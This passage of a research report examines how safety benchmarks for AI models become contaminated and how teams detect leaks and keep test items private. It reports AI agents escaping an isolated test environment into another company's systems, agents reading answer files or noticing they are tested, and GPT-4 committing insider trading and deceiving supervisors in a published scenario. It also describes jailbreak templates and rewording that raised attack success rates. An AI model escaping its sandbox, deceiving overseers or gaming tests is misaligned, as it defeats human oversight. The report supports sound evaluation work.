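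Temporal contamination is the type of contamination least relevant to safety tests, because few test items depend on recent news. Refusing to forge a doctor's note was right in 2024 and is still right. The investment example is an exception. An older model has to detect warning signs over several messages, while a newer one may recognise the scheme by name. That would be good behaviour in a deployed chatbot, but it would spoil a test of how well models detect warning signs.

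Distributional contamination fits safety tests best, but it is hard to separate from legitimate training. It becomes a problem if the model learns to refuse anything that follows a familiar series of steps. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing in advance changes that shouldn't affect the ability being tested, such as new names and numbers, and comparing scores before and after. In the doctor's note example, new names would leave the steps and the right response unchanged, so a model that reacts only to the steps would pass both times. A safety version of this check should therefore include conversations that pursue the same harmful goal through different steps, and harmless conversations that follow the familiar steps.

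During a run, an agent can get answers from files left in the test environment, from the web or by breaking out of the environment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. This type of contamination is specific to a run, so the same benchmark may give a clean result at a laboratory that turns web access off and a contaminated one at a laboratory that leaves it on.

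An answer file gives an agent little help on a test made up only of harmful requests, since the answer is nearly always to refuse. An agent that finds the file mainly learns that it is being tested. Angulo and colleagues exclude evaluation awareness from their five-type taxonomy because it carries no information about the answer, so the most likely effect of finding the file would fall outside the taxonomy. If the benchmark also includes harmless twins of the harmful requests, the file does reveal answers, because it shows which requests are harmful.

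The types can be hard to apply even to tests of ability. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders check how 41 documents reported on each type, and they often disagreed about acquired contamination. Ten of the 18 disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether the type applied to the evaluation at all. The documents contained so little information about the derivative and distributional types that the outsiders had almost nothing to disagree about.

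### What a private test set prevents

Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that keeping a test set private prevents only direct contamination. This is largely true by definition, because they call an exposure direct if privacy would have prevented it and derivative if it would not have. No experiment could therefore show that privacy prevents derivative contamination. Experiments could, however, test whether derivative contamination changes scores enough to matter.

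The claim is too strong for acquired contamination. Angulo and colleagues themselves write that a private set is compromised once it can be reached online. So while a set is private and no copy is online, an agent can't get the answers from the web, although it might still find them in the test environment.

Keeping a test set private does not always keep it out of training data. Angulo and colleagues assume that the private set stays isolated, but testing a commercial model normally means sending the items to its developer. If the developer keeps the logs and trains on them, the items enter the training data directly, even though the team never published anything.

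The claim about distributional contamination is better supported. Maple and colleagues describe MLCommons' general safety benchmark, which has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. A developer can learn the style of the prompts from the practice set. Version 0.5 of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark applied known jailbreak techniques to ordinary safety prompts, and a developer could train against those techniques too. The private items can therefore stay secret while their style and the attacks applied to them are public, though this doesn't show that any developer gained an unfair advantage.

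### Base models that recite test items

The clearest recent evidence of direct contamination comes from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, not safety. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined four base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns models into chatbots. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so if given a test question, it may answer it and then write more questions.

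Qin and colleagues used this tendency as a test. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it write until it reached a length limit. They compared the extra questions it wrote with the rest of the benchmark, leaving out anything that had appeared in the input. If a model writes out a complete test question that wasn't in its input, with the correct answer, it very probably saw that question in training. One model also reproduced a typo from the original.

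Under their matching rule, an item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the whole question together with any answer options or accompanying passage and the reference answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works doesn't count either.

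Under this rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval and MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 73.8%, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base. ERNIE also leaked 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, while DeepSeek and Hy3 leaked none of it.

The strict rule misses some leaks. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but its own reference solutions, and ERNIE's leak rate on it was only 6.1%. The rate rose to 98.8% when Qin and colleagues required only the question to match. The rule can also produce false alarms. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often guess the other. The rule flagged 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked across the four models, but Qin and colleagues don't treat those matches as evidence of leakage.

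They then rescored the models on all 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong and keeping the total number of items the same.

| Base model | Original average | Average after rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the rescoring, ERNIE fell from first place to last. Its first place is clearly unreliable, but the study doesn't establish that it is the weakest of the four models, because the rescoring assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked item by itself. ERNIE's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 91.21 to 17.21, and its real ability is probably well above the lower figure. On MATH-500, where the strict rule found no leaks in any model, ERNIE had the highest score of the four. The rescoring also penalises the WinoGrande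 matches, which account for about a third of DeepSeek's small loss.

Leaks can affect fine-tuned models too. Qin and colleagues repeated a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an AI agent, on computer tasks with hidden grading rules. According to an automatic judge, the agent stated rules it had never received on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In the original study, by Schaeffer and Räuker, the agent kept following such a rule after the researchers had changed the task to contradict it. Similarly, a safety-trained model might remember that the doctor's note conversation calls for a refusal, and refuse even when the user is changed to a clinic manager with an acceptable request.

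Neither experiment tested safety, so this is only an analogy. Someone could run the continuation test on a list of harmful prompts, but a match would show only that the model had seen the prompts, not that it had learned to refuse them or that its safety score had gone up. Most harmful prompts also have no fixed reference answer, so the strictest part of the matching rule couldn't be applied to them.

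### Test items and attack patterns

The doctor's note conversation is a test item. Its attack pattern, in which a user who has been refused asks for the parts one at a time, also works for other goals. Deleting every copy of the conversation from the training data would not remove the pattern, because people can also describe it in papers, discuss it on forums and build it into software. HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks reuse attack patterns across many goals. The 1,212 prompts that Chang and colleagues used from this set combine 300 harmful requests with only 91 attack templates.

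Most overlap checks search training data for individual test items. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method, compared its training data and that of rival methods with the evaluation prompts. One rival's training set shared topics with the attack benchmarks but contained none of their exact prompts. This is evidence against copying, but the check could not rule out shared attack patterns.

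The most obvious way a published attack might affect later models is that developers train against it and the model learns to refuse anything with similar wording. Chang and colleagues came closest to measuring this directly, by training the same small base models on two different sets of public safety data. Changing the data altered which prompts the models failed on, but almost entirely within WildJailbreak. The original data included training examples from WildJailbreak, so safety training may work best on attacks from a familiar source. However, the researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, used models with one billion parameters, and looked at which prompts worked rather than how many.

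Baszta provides weaker evidence that the benefit can extend further. On PolyGuardPrompts-PL, wrapping harmful requests in role play or fiction lowered Baszta's F1 by 1.9 points and that of Sójka, an older Polish classifier, by 8.7. Górski and colleagues attribute Baszta's smaller drop to its synthetic training prompts, which resembled jailbreaks but followed a different benchmark's style. But the two classifiers' training data differed in many other ways, and the 95% interval for the difference between their drops just includes zero.

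Published attacks could also teach models the unwanted behaviour. JailbreakBench's archive includes successful attacks together with the responses they produced. A model pretrained on such a transcript learns to predict the harmful response as well as the request. Later safety training may or may not undo this. None of the studies above measured the effect, so they can't show whether it is large or negligible, or whether learning to recognise attacks outweighs it.

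Researchers could measure the effect of published attacks by training copies of one base model on the attacks with refusals, on the same attacks with no replies, and on unrelated text of the same length, then testing every copy on new goals and their harmless counterparts. They would need to repeat this with other base models, because with only one they could mistake a quirk of its pretraining run for an effect of the attacks. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models and compared which jailbreaks worked on each. The correlation was 0.984 when two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their safety-training examples, but 0.811 when the pretraining run also differed but used the same data.

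Published attacks also provide material for automated attackers, such as the generator behind *MultiBreak*. *Self-ReSET* (2026), a study of how models can recover from unsafe reasoning, used an attacker model released by other researchers to write new prompts for the goals in StrongREJECT. These examples show that people reuse published material, but they don't measure how much stronger the attacks are as a result. Measuring that would require testing attackers built with and without the published material on the same new goals and target models.

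The test would need several target models, because an attack that is unusually successful on one may not be on another. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the same one of the 91 templates was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. A team that builds its attacker from last year's most successful published attacks may therefore get a lower attack success rate on a new model simply because those attacks suited the old one.

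## Checking whether a score is contaminated

Developers rarely publish their training data, so a benchmark team usually has to look for contamination in the scores. If a model does well on 200 published items because it trained on them, it should do worse on 200 new items that are equally hard. The difficulty is showing that the new items are equally hard.

### The excess gap

The check has five steps:

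1. Write a fresh parallel set, meaning new items that match the published ones in content, form and difficulty. The counterpart of the forged doctor's note could be a forged landlord's reference, with the same number of messages and a similar user.
2. Run both sets on a few older models and replace fresh items until the failure rates are close.
3. Run both sets on the tested model, with the same attacker, attempt budget and judge.
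4. Run both sets on a reference model that finished training before the team published the first set. It should not be one of the models from step 2.
5. Subtract the reference model's gap from the tested model's gap.

The reference model can't have trained on the benchmark, so its gap estimates how much harder the fresh set is. Suppose that each set has 200 items and the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

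| | Public items failed | Fresh items failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 3% | 15% | 12 points |
| Reference model | 8% | 12% | 4 points |

The fresh set seems to be about 4 points harder, which leaves an excess gap of

(15 − 3) − (12 − 8) = 8 points.

Each of the four failure rates has a sampling error. If the four are independent, their variances add up, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √[(0.03 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 200] = 0.08,

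or 8 points. The interval runs from about zero to 16 points, so the result is inconclusive. The data fit a model that gained nothing from the publication about as well as one that gained 16 points. With 800 items in each set the margin would halve to 4 points, and the same failure rates would give an interval of 4 to 12.

The independence assumption is rarely true here, because both models are tested on the same items and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Suppose the reference model also fails on 5 of the tested model's 6 public failures and 15 of its 30 fresh failures. An analysis that compares the models item by item then has a margin of about 6 points instead of 8, which gives an interval of 2 to 14 points. The team can compute this interval from the same resampling of goals that it used for the ASR. It should choose this analysis in advance, not after the simpler one gives a disappointing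 result.

The subtraction also assumes that a harder set adds the same number of points to every model's failure rate, which is doubtful for a model that fails only 3% of the time. The reference model's odds of failing are about 1.6 times as high on the fresh set as on the public one. Multiplying the tested model's odds by the same factor predicts a failure rate of 4.6% on the fresh set instead of 7%, which raises the excess to 10.4 points. The data give no way to tell which estimate is right.

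Most problems come from the reference model. The fresh set should be harder for it than the published set by about as much as it would be for an uncontaminated version of the tested model. An older reference model may lose track of long conversations or miss hints that a newer tested model would catch. The newer model may also have trained on similar attacks, which would help it with the published items even if it had never seen them. "Finished training" must also include fine-tuning. A company can update a commercial model without changing its name, so an open-weight model with a dated file is safer.

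Evaluators should also check the judge's accuracy on both the published and fresh items, because a judge that raises more false alarms on the fresh items would create a score gap even without contamination. They should run the same calculation on the harmless twins to detect a model that has learned to refuse anything resembling the published conversations.

### Several reference models, and why rewording isn't enough

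Using many reference models deals with part of the problem. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, took 20 models from established developers, tested them on an original benchmark D and a comparison benchmark, and fitted a curve H that predicts the score on the first from the score on the second. The estimated effect of contamination on a model M is then

δ = score of M on D − H(score of M on the comparison benchmark).

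In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark, so the curve predicts that it will score 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. Using the curve avoids assuming that a harder set lowers every model's score by the same number of points.

If some of the reference models are contaminated too, δ measures only how much more the tested model benefited than they did, so it understates the effect of contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore tested each reference model against the others and dropped one, Mistral 7B v0.1, whose score on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K was about 8 points higher than expected.

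The comparison benchmark can be a reworded copy of the original, a set of new items of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill. In a test on 61 deliberately contaminated models, new items exposed 60 of them. Reworded copies exposed 41 of the 46 that had trained on the exact test items, and couldn't be expected to expose the other 15, which had trained on rewordings. A different benchmark is the riskiest choice. The small model Phi-2 seemed to have an excess of 39 points on GSM8K, but most of that was probably because the comparison benchmark was multiple-choice and didn't let it work through the problem.

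A newer experiment shows how badly a reworded copy can fail. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out which was correct. Singh then fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task one copy had been given the answer and the other could only guess. Comparing the two copies on the same task removes any difference in difficulty. Across two models and two kinds of task, exposure to the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points.

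The gain from exposure mostly survived rewording. For Gemma 4 31B on database tasks, exposure added 10.66 points on the original wording and 10.31 on a paraphrase. Comparing only those two versions would have shown a gap of 0.35 points and made the model look uncontaminated. When Singh also changed the structure of the task, the gain fell to 5.6 points, so even that comparison would have missed about half the effect. These were programming tasks with secret answers, and nobody has run the same experiment on refusals. But a refusal ought to carry over to a paraphrase at least as easily, because the right response doesn't change, so a reworded doctor's note conversation is a poor substitute for a new one.

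In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned new math problems to mirror GSM8K and found that accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set. Small differences between the two sets could explain some of that gap. However, models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps, which a difference in difficulty would not obviously produce.

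The evidence is stronger still if it is clear in advance, from documentation, which models should have a gap. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) did this for an African-language benchmark on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Text matching traced its items to an older benchmark, XNLI, and two models were documented as having trained on one part of XNLI. Those two models scored 11 to 27 points lower on the other part. A safety team could do something similar if a developer disclosed which public jailbreak collections it had used.

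### Guardrail classifiers on new prompts

Safety researchers have compared results on public and new prompts, though usually without a reference model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, by Richard Young (November 2025), tested ten classifiers on both. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points.

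The sources Young lists contain 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The discrepancy is in the number of harmless prompts, which is 610 in the list and 510 in the total.

By the stated totals, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. This difference alone can cause a large drop in accuracy. LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of all harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of all harmful ones. If those rates had been the same on both sets, its accuracy would still have fallen from about 51% to 27%. Its actual accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, so nearly all of the drop could come from the different mix of harmless and harmful prompts. The same calculation accounts for about 5 points of Granite-Guardian's 6.5-point drop, but only 3 points of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop, which needs another explanation.

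Difficulty is an obvious possible explanation, since many of the new prompts hid their purpose behind ordinary research or business. On the business prompts, the ten classifiers together were wrong 96.8% of the time, and the best caught only a quarter. The classifiers came from seven organisations and had different training data, but all failed on these prompts, which suggests that the prompts are hard for classifiers in general. Memorised public prompts could still have contributed to Qwen3Guard's 91.0%. Young acknowledges that the study can't separate difficulty from memorisation, and it used only single messages. Separating them would require equal numbers of blunt and subtle new prompts, with the same share of harmless prompts as in the public set.

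*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop. It compares its own classifier, also called GuardNet, with others on a set of 50 prompts that partly overlaps with public data, and on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that it describes as unseen by every classifier.

| Classifier | F1, overlapping set | F1, unseen set |
|---|---|---|
| protectai-v2 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GuardNet | 0.92 | 0.714 |

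They treat the fall from 1.000 to 0.000 as evidence that protectai-v2 had memorised public attacks, but the two sets contain different kinds of prompts. The smaller set has jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text a model processes). The JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests with no attack wording, and half of them are harmless. A classifier built to detect attack wording would find little in them, and protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

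The scores are also hard to trust. The table in *GuardNet* gives each classifier's best F1 across all decision thresholds. Flagging everything would score 0.667 here, as it would on the 200-goal benchmark, so the reported 0.000 can't be a best F1. GuardNet's own 0.714 is only slightly better than that 0.667. Its 0.92 on the smaller set comes from the threshold that worked best on those 50 prompts, and at the default threshold it scored about 0.77. Overlap with public data may have raised both classifiers' scores on the small set, but this comparison doesn't show by how much.

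### Trigger words in AdvBench and HarmBench

The old public sets have a peculiarity that makes them hard to match. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are full of what they call triggering cues, words and phrases with openly negative associations that few real attackers would use. They had a language model rewrite each request without these cues while keeping its purpose and details, and sent both versions to ten models. These are the average attack success rates:

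| Dataset | Original wording | Without trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |

The rewriting sometimes also changed the setting of a request, so the new wording may not explain the whole increase. Even so, a low attack success rate on the original AdvBench is weak evidence of how a model handles the same aims when they are worded differently.

The table doesn't prove contamination, even though the rewritten requests were new and the originals had been public for years, because a model that had never seen AdvBench might also find blunt requests easier to refuse. For anyone writing a parallel set, the main lesson is that wording can affect the gap. Fresh items with subtler wording could produce a gap of 80 points in a model that has seen none of the benchmark. If the fresh items repeat the trigger words, a model that reacts only to those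 words will pass both sets, and the excess gap will be close to zero. The team can write both kinds and report them separately, using the blunt items to test for contamination and the subtle ones to test whether the model's ability to refuse extends beyond blunt requests.

Repeated requests in the old benchmarks also affect the excess-gap calculation. Golchin and Wetter measured the similarity of AdvBench's requests and found that more than 45% had a near-identical partner, so a calculation based on AdvBench should use a wider margin.

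### When a model does worse on the published version

Exposure could make a model look safer than it is, but it might also make the model look less safe. Henselmans and Libert tested one well-known scenario for the Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, and reported the results in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (January 2026). In the scenario, by Scheurer and colleagues, an AI agent under pressure at work has the chance to trade on inside information and should refuse.

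The experiment used 200 rewordings, 50 in each of four groups: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. Each model was run 100 times on the original and on every rewording, about 20,000 runs per model. Llama 3.3 committed insider trading in more than 85% of its runs on the original and in 1% on shorter versions. Qwen 3's rate rose from roughly 0% on much shorter versions to about 30% on slightly shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time.

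Henselmans and Libert suggest that newer models trained on the published scenario and that this created a blind spot around it. This is plausible because the original research found that GPT-4 would trade illegally and then deceive its supervisors about it, so a model trained on text about the scenario may have read about an assistant that gave in. The timing also gives some support. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a longer account of the same work, dates the scenario's first release to November 2023. Llama 2 came out before that, and its results on the original did not stand out from its results on other versions of similar length.

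Still, the cause is unproven, and length is a serious alternative explanation. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 also failed more often on rewordings of about the same length as the original, which suggests the exact published wording was not essential. A much shorter version may leave out some of the pressure that makes the agent give in. Llama 2 also failed more often as the scenario grew longer, even though it had presumably never seen the scenario before.

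Wording alone can also cause swings this large. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier study of the same scenario, changed only surface features such as phrasing and formatting, and three models went from never breaking the law to breaking it 70% to 88% of the time. An unusually high failure rate on one version is therefore weak evidence of contamination. A better test would take a dozen published scenarios and a dozen new ones, reword them all in the same way, and check whether the original version stands out from its rewordings more often among the published scenarios.

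The excess gap can therefore be negative, so the team should use an interval that allows for negative values. An average could also hide both effects. If exposure lowered the failure rate by 10 points on half the published items and raised it by 10 points on the other half, the excess gap would be zero. Running each item many times, as Henselmans and Libert did, lets the team look for individual items with strange results.

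### Clean splits and deliberate leaks

Every comparison above began after the original items were public. A team can avoid much of the matching problem by writing all its items together and publishing only some of them. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, did this at Meta with 820 reasoning problems, 615 of them now public and 205 private. They scored 47 combinations of model and settings on each part, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.97.

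The agreement shows that the public and private parts rank models in nearly the same way, which makes the private part a good basis for judging later models. It is not evidence that publication did no harm, because all 820 problems were still private when the models took the test. A correlation is also a weak test for contamination. If every model gained 10 points on the public part, the correlation would stay the same, and one contaminated model among 47 would barely change it.

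The size of the gap between each model's public and private scores is more useful. Patel and colleagues measure ability on a scale where the models span about 3 units, and the median gap was 0.13. They plan to review any future model whose gap is more than twice its standard error, which may be too strict. Their overall scores on all 820 problems have a margin of about 0.05, and if the error grows in the usual way as the number of problems shrinks, the threshold is roughly 0.12. About half of the models in the study would then have been flagged, even though none of them could have been exposed to the problems. A safer threshold would be based on the gaps for these clean models, 95% of which were below about 0.45.

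Each of their problems took about 11 hours of human work, including review. At that rate, a new set of 800 items would take 8,800 hours, or more than four years of one person's time. Conversations with harmful goals may be quicker or slower to write, but few teams could write a new set of that size for every suspicious score.

Knowing how a contaminated model scores is as useful as having a clean split, which shows how an uncontaminated one scores. In the 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues deliberately contaminated two models. Their benchmark measures potentially harmful errors in AI advice on medical cases, and they published some of the cases and kept the rest private. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the public cases in its input, and fine-tuned a smaller medical model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, on them. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases but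 not on the private ones. None of the models they were evaluating showed this pattern, and across those models the public and private scores correlated at 0.95.

This is a good control because it proves that the comparison would catch a flagrant leak, but it doesn't prove that the comparison would catch a mild one. A model trained on a huge collection that includes a few copies of the test has had much less exposure to it than a model that can read the cases as it answers. The gains of 3 to 11 points in *LeakScale* are probably closer to what a team would have to detect, and the models in that study had seen each answer dozens of times.

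Neither *GIM* nor *NOHARM* tests manipulation, but the team with the 200-goal benchmark could borrow both methods. Before releasing anything, it could run several models on the public and private halves and record the gap between each model's two scores. Then it could fine-tune one copy of an open model on the public conversations with refusals added, and another copy on the same number of unrelated refusals. If the first copy has a larger gap than the second, the check works for a leak of that size. Repeating this with progressively fewer public conversations would show the smallest leak the check can detect.

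### What each check can show

Some methods examine the model itself for signs that it was trained on the benchmark. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three statistical detectors on 25 models, in cases where they already knew whether the model had been trained on the benchmark. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 tests.

The most successful method compares the model's confidence on the suspect text with its confidence on similar text it was not trained on. It gave false alarms when the two texts differed in style or source, the same matching problem that affects parallel sets. A second method builds its own comparison text and needs far more data than a benchmark contains. The third, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model other items from the same dataset lowers its confidence. In one experiment, it reported contamination in all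 32 tests, although the models had trained on only half of the texts.

These experiments used about 2,000 texts per dataset, ten times as many as the 200-goal benchmark has. The detectors also need access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of the training data are still the most reliable evidence. Two detectors can also disagree without either being wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that exact copies, paraphrases, solution templates and public discussion of a benchmark may each affect a score differently, and no detector observes all of them.

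| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh parallel set with reference models | The model does unusually well or badly on the published items | Whether exposure to those items is the cause |
| Reworded copies of published items | The score depends on the exact wording | Any gain that carries over to a paraphrase |
| Private part written at the same time | A later model's gap is larger than those of clean models | Gains from attack patterns that both parts share |
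| Deliberately contaminated model | The comparison can detect a leak of a known size | Whether any other model has trained on the items |
| Continuation test, in which a base model writes out test items | The model very probably saw those items | How much its safety score changed |
| Statistical detectors | Signs of training, given well-matched unseen text | A reliable verdict on a small benchmark |
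| Training records | Which known copies entered the training data | The effect on the score, or copies that nobody recorded |

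## Holding test items back

Several of these checks need a held-out set, which is a group of test items that the team keeps from developers and the public. Holding items back can keep them out of training data if the team can run the test without revealing them, but a model may still learn the same attack patterns elsewhere.

Teams have four main ways to do this, and can combine them.

| Arrangement | Who sees the items | Who can check the result | What an outsider must take on trust |
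|---|---|---|---|
| Everything private | The team, and usually the companies whose models it tests | Only people the team lets in | The quality of the items, the scoring and the equal treatment of all models |
| Public practice set, hidden official set | Everyone sees the practice items | Anyone can repeat the practice test, but only insiders can check the official one | That the two sets are alike, and that the official score is right |
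| Release after a delay | The team at first, then everyone | Anyone, after the release | The score until then, and that the released items are the ones the team used |
| Testing by a third party | The third party and the authors of the items | The third party | The third party's competence and independence |

A team that delays the release of its test items can still prove that it hasn't swapped them. On the day of the test, it publishes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single letter. After the release, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

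Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, argue for hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. They define the design as what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content includes the prompts, the answer keys, and the rules for scoring each answer and combining the scores. Hiding all the scoring rules goes too far for a multi-turn benchmark, because nobody can interpret an attack success rate (ASR) without knowing its unit, the attempt budget and the judge's threshold. The team should publish those even if it hides every goal.

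### AILuminate

MLCommons uses a practice set and a hidden official set for AILuminate, its family of safety benchmarks. The main safety test has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones in each of three languages, English, French and Chinese. Anyone can download a demonstration set containing a tenth of the practice prompts, and MLCommons supplies the rest on request.

MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says that outside suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons divided them into a practice set and an official set. If the division was random, the two sets should be about equally hard, so it would be worth investigating a model that did much better on the practice set.

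MLCommons' *Technical Users* page describes three ways to take the test. The demo uses 1,200 openly licensed prompts and an open-source judge. An online practice test uses about half of all the prompts and closely predicts the official result, but developers can't publish its results under the MLCommons name. For the official test, the developer contacts MLCommons, which tests the model with the secret prompts and a private judge, then validates the result for publication. An outsider can repeat the demo but has to trust MLCommons for the official grade.

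The jailbreak benchmark began with less secrecy. For version 0.5, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took prompts from the practice set and applied widely known jailbreaks to them, so neither the prompts nor the attacks were secret. Their main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses without the attack − share of safe responses under attack.

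A model with a small gap can still be unsafe. Suppose one model's share of safe responses falls from 98% to 88% under attack, and another's falls from 70% to 65%. The second model has the smaller gap but is far less safe, so readers need both rates as well as the difference. Contamination can also make a model look less resilient. If the model has learned to refuse the plain practice prompts but not the disguised ones, its rate without an attack rises and the gap widens.

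In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 text systems got a lower grade under attack than without it, and six of those fell two grades on a five-grade scale. None got more than "Good", the middle grade. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, as it does for all benchmarks still in development, so outsiders couldn't try to reproduce the grades or use them to choose a system.

Goel and colleagues planned version 1.0 for early 2026. Maple and colleagues describe the finished version, which keeps the attacks private too. The rise in unsafe responses they reported amounts to an average resilience gap of about 7.6 points.

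All of these tests use single messages. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the benchmark therefore leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction. The resilience gap would work just as well for conversations, although keeping the conversations secret is harder. In the invented results for the 200-goal benchmark, the model stayed safe on 97% of harmful goals when they were requested directly and on 80% in conversation, a gap of 17 points.

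### Custody from authorship to disposal

Keeping test items secret depends first on the people who write them, because they know what the items say. Contracted suppliers wrote AILuminate's first prompts. MLCommons (2026) now plans to involve its own staff, volunteers from member organisations, authenticated members of the public and hired specialists. This should make the prompts more varied, but more people will know some of them. MLCommons also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and how they wrote it, and why it was included, which would help trace a leak.

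The team with the 200 goals could give each author only a few of them and choose which to hide after the writing is finished, so that authors don't know which of their items are secret. It should also tell authors not to polish their drafts with a commercial chatbot, because pasting in the doctor's note conversation, for example, would show it to the company that runs the chatbot.

The finished items belong in encrypted storage, apart from any code that the team shares. The attacker's instructions, the judge's worked examples and the harmless twins belong there too, since each can reveal what the harmful items are. An access record should show who opened which version, when and why. If several organisations need copies, the team can give each a slightly different one, for example with a different name for the made-up clinic, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the organisation that received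 it.

Logs of a hidden test need the same protection as the test itself, because a complete log contains a copy of the test items. In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs, including everything they sent to the model and everything it returned. This is sensible, because nobody can recheck the judge's decisions without the logs.

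An agreement to delete test materials needs a deadline and a list of what to delete. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, which covers another evaluation programme, commits NIST to deleting a provider's proprietary software and data within 60 days of the project's end, except for one copy that it may keep in a secure location to show that it complied with the rules. That clause protects the company being tested, but a benchmark team needs a similar promise from the company to delete the prompts, the logs and any backups.

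Official guidance is still fairly general. In January 2026, CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published draft voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, open for comment until 31 March (announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to the Network's guide, which builds on that draft, keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. The guide doesn't cover safeguard testing, so teams that test refusals have to adapt its advice themselves.

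### What a test run gives away

Truong and colleagues compare AI benchmarks with the SAT, the American university entrance exam, which also keeps its current questions secret. A student remembers a few SAT questions at most, but the developer of a commercial model receives every benchmark item in full and may record it.

A multi-turn test shows the developer more than the one prompt per goal in a single-message test. Each turn reveals more about how the attacker responds to a refusal and which line of questioning it tries next, until the log contains the whole method. For the harmful goals, one pass through the 200-goal benchmark involves up to 4,200 messages: 200 direct requests and two sets of 200 conversations with ten messages each. The harmless twins involve the same number, so the developer could receive 42,000 messages over five repetitions.

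Companies other than the target's developer may also see the test items. If the attacker is a commercial model, its provider receives instructions that state the harmful goal outright, which the target may never see. If the judge is commercial too, a third company receives the goal together with the finished conversation. Running open-weight models as attacker and judge on the team's own computers avoids both leaks. If the target is also an open-weight model, the team can run the whole test on its own computers.

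Otherwise, much depends on what the company does with its logs. The Network notes that data retention varies by provider, and the same model may be available from several. Before the first run, the team should get written answers about how long the provider keeps messages, who can read them and whether it may train on them. The team should also ask whether different rules apply to messages that an abuse filter has flagged, because a safety benchmark will often set off such filters.

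MLCommons deals with the filters through agreements in which providers authorise it to send test prompts. Without these agreements, thousands of prompts written to provoke harmful responses would look like an attack. The agreement should also require the provider to delete the prompts, since permission to send them doesn't guarantee deletion. An approved channel also lets the provider identify the test traffic, which it could in principle treat more cautiously than ordinary requests. The team can check for this by sending a few expendable items through an ordinary account, if the provider's terms allow it, and comparing the results.

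Scale AI, which sells training data and runs private leaderboards called SEAL, is stricter. According to Truong and colleagues, it blocks models that may already have seen the prompts through their interfaces. This protects the ranking, but a developer whose earlier model took the test may be unable to enter its next model.

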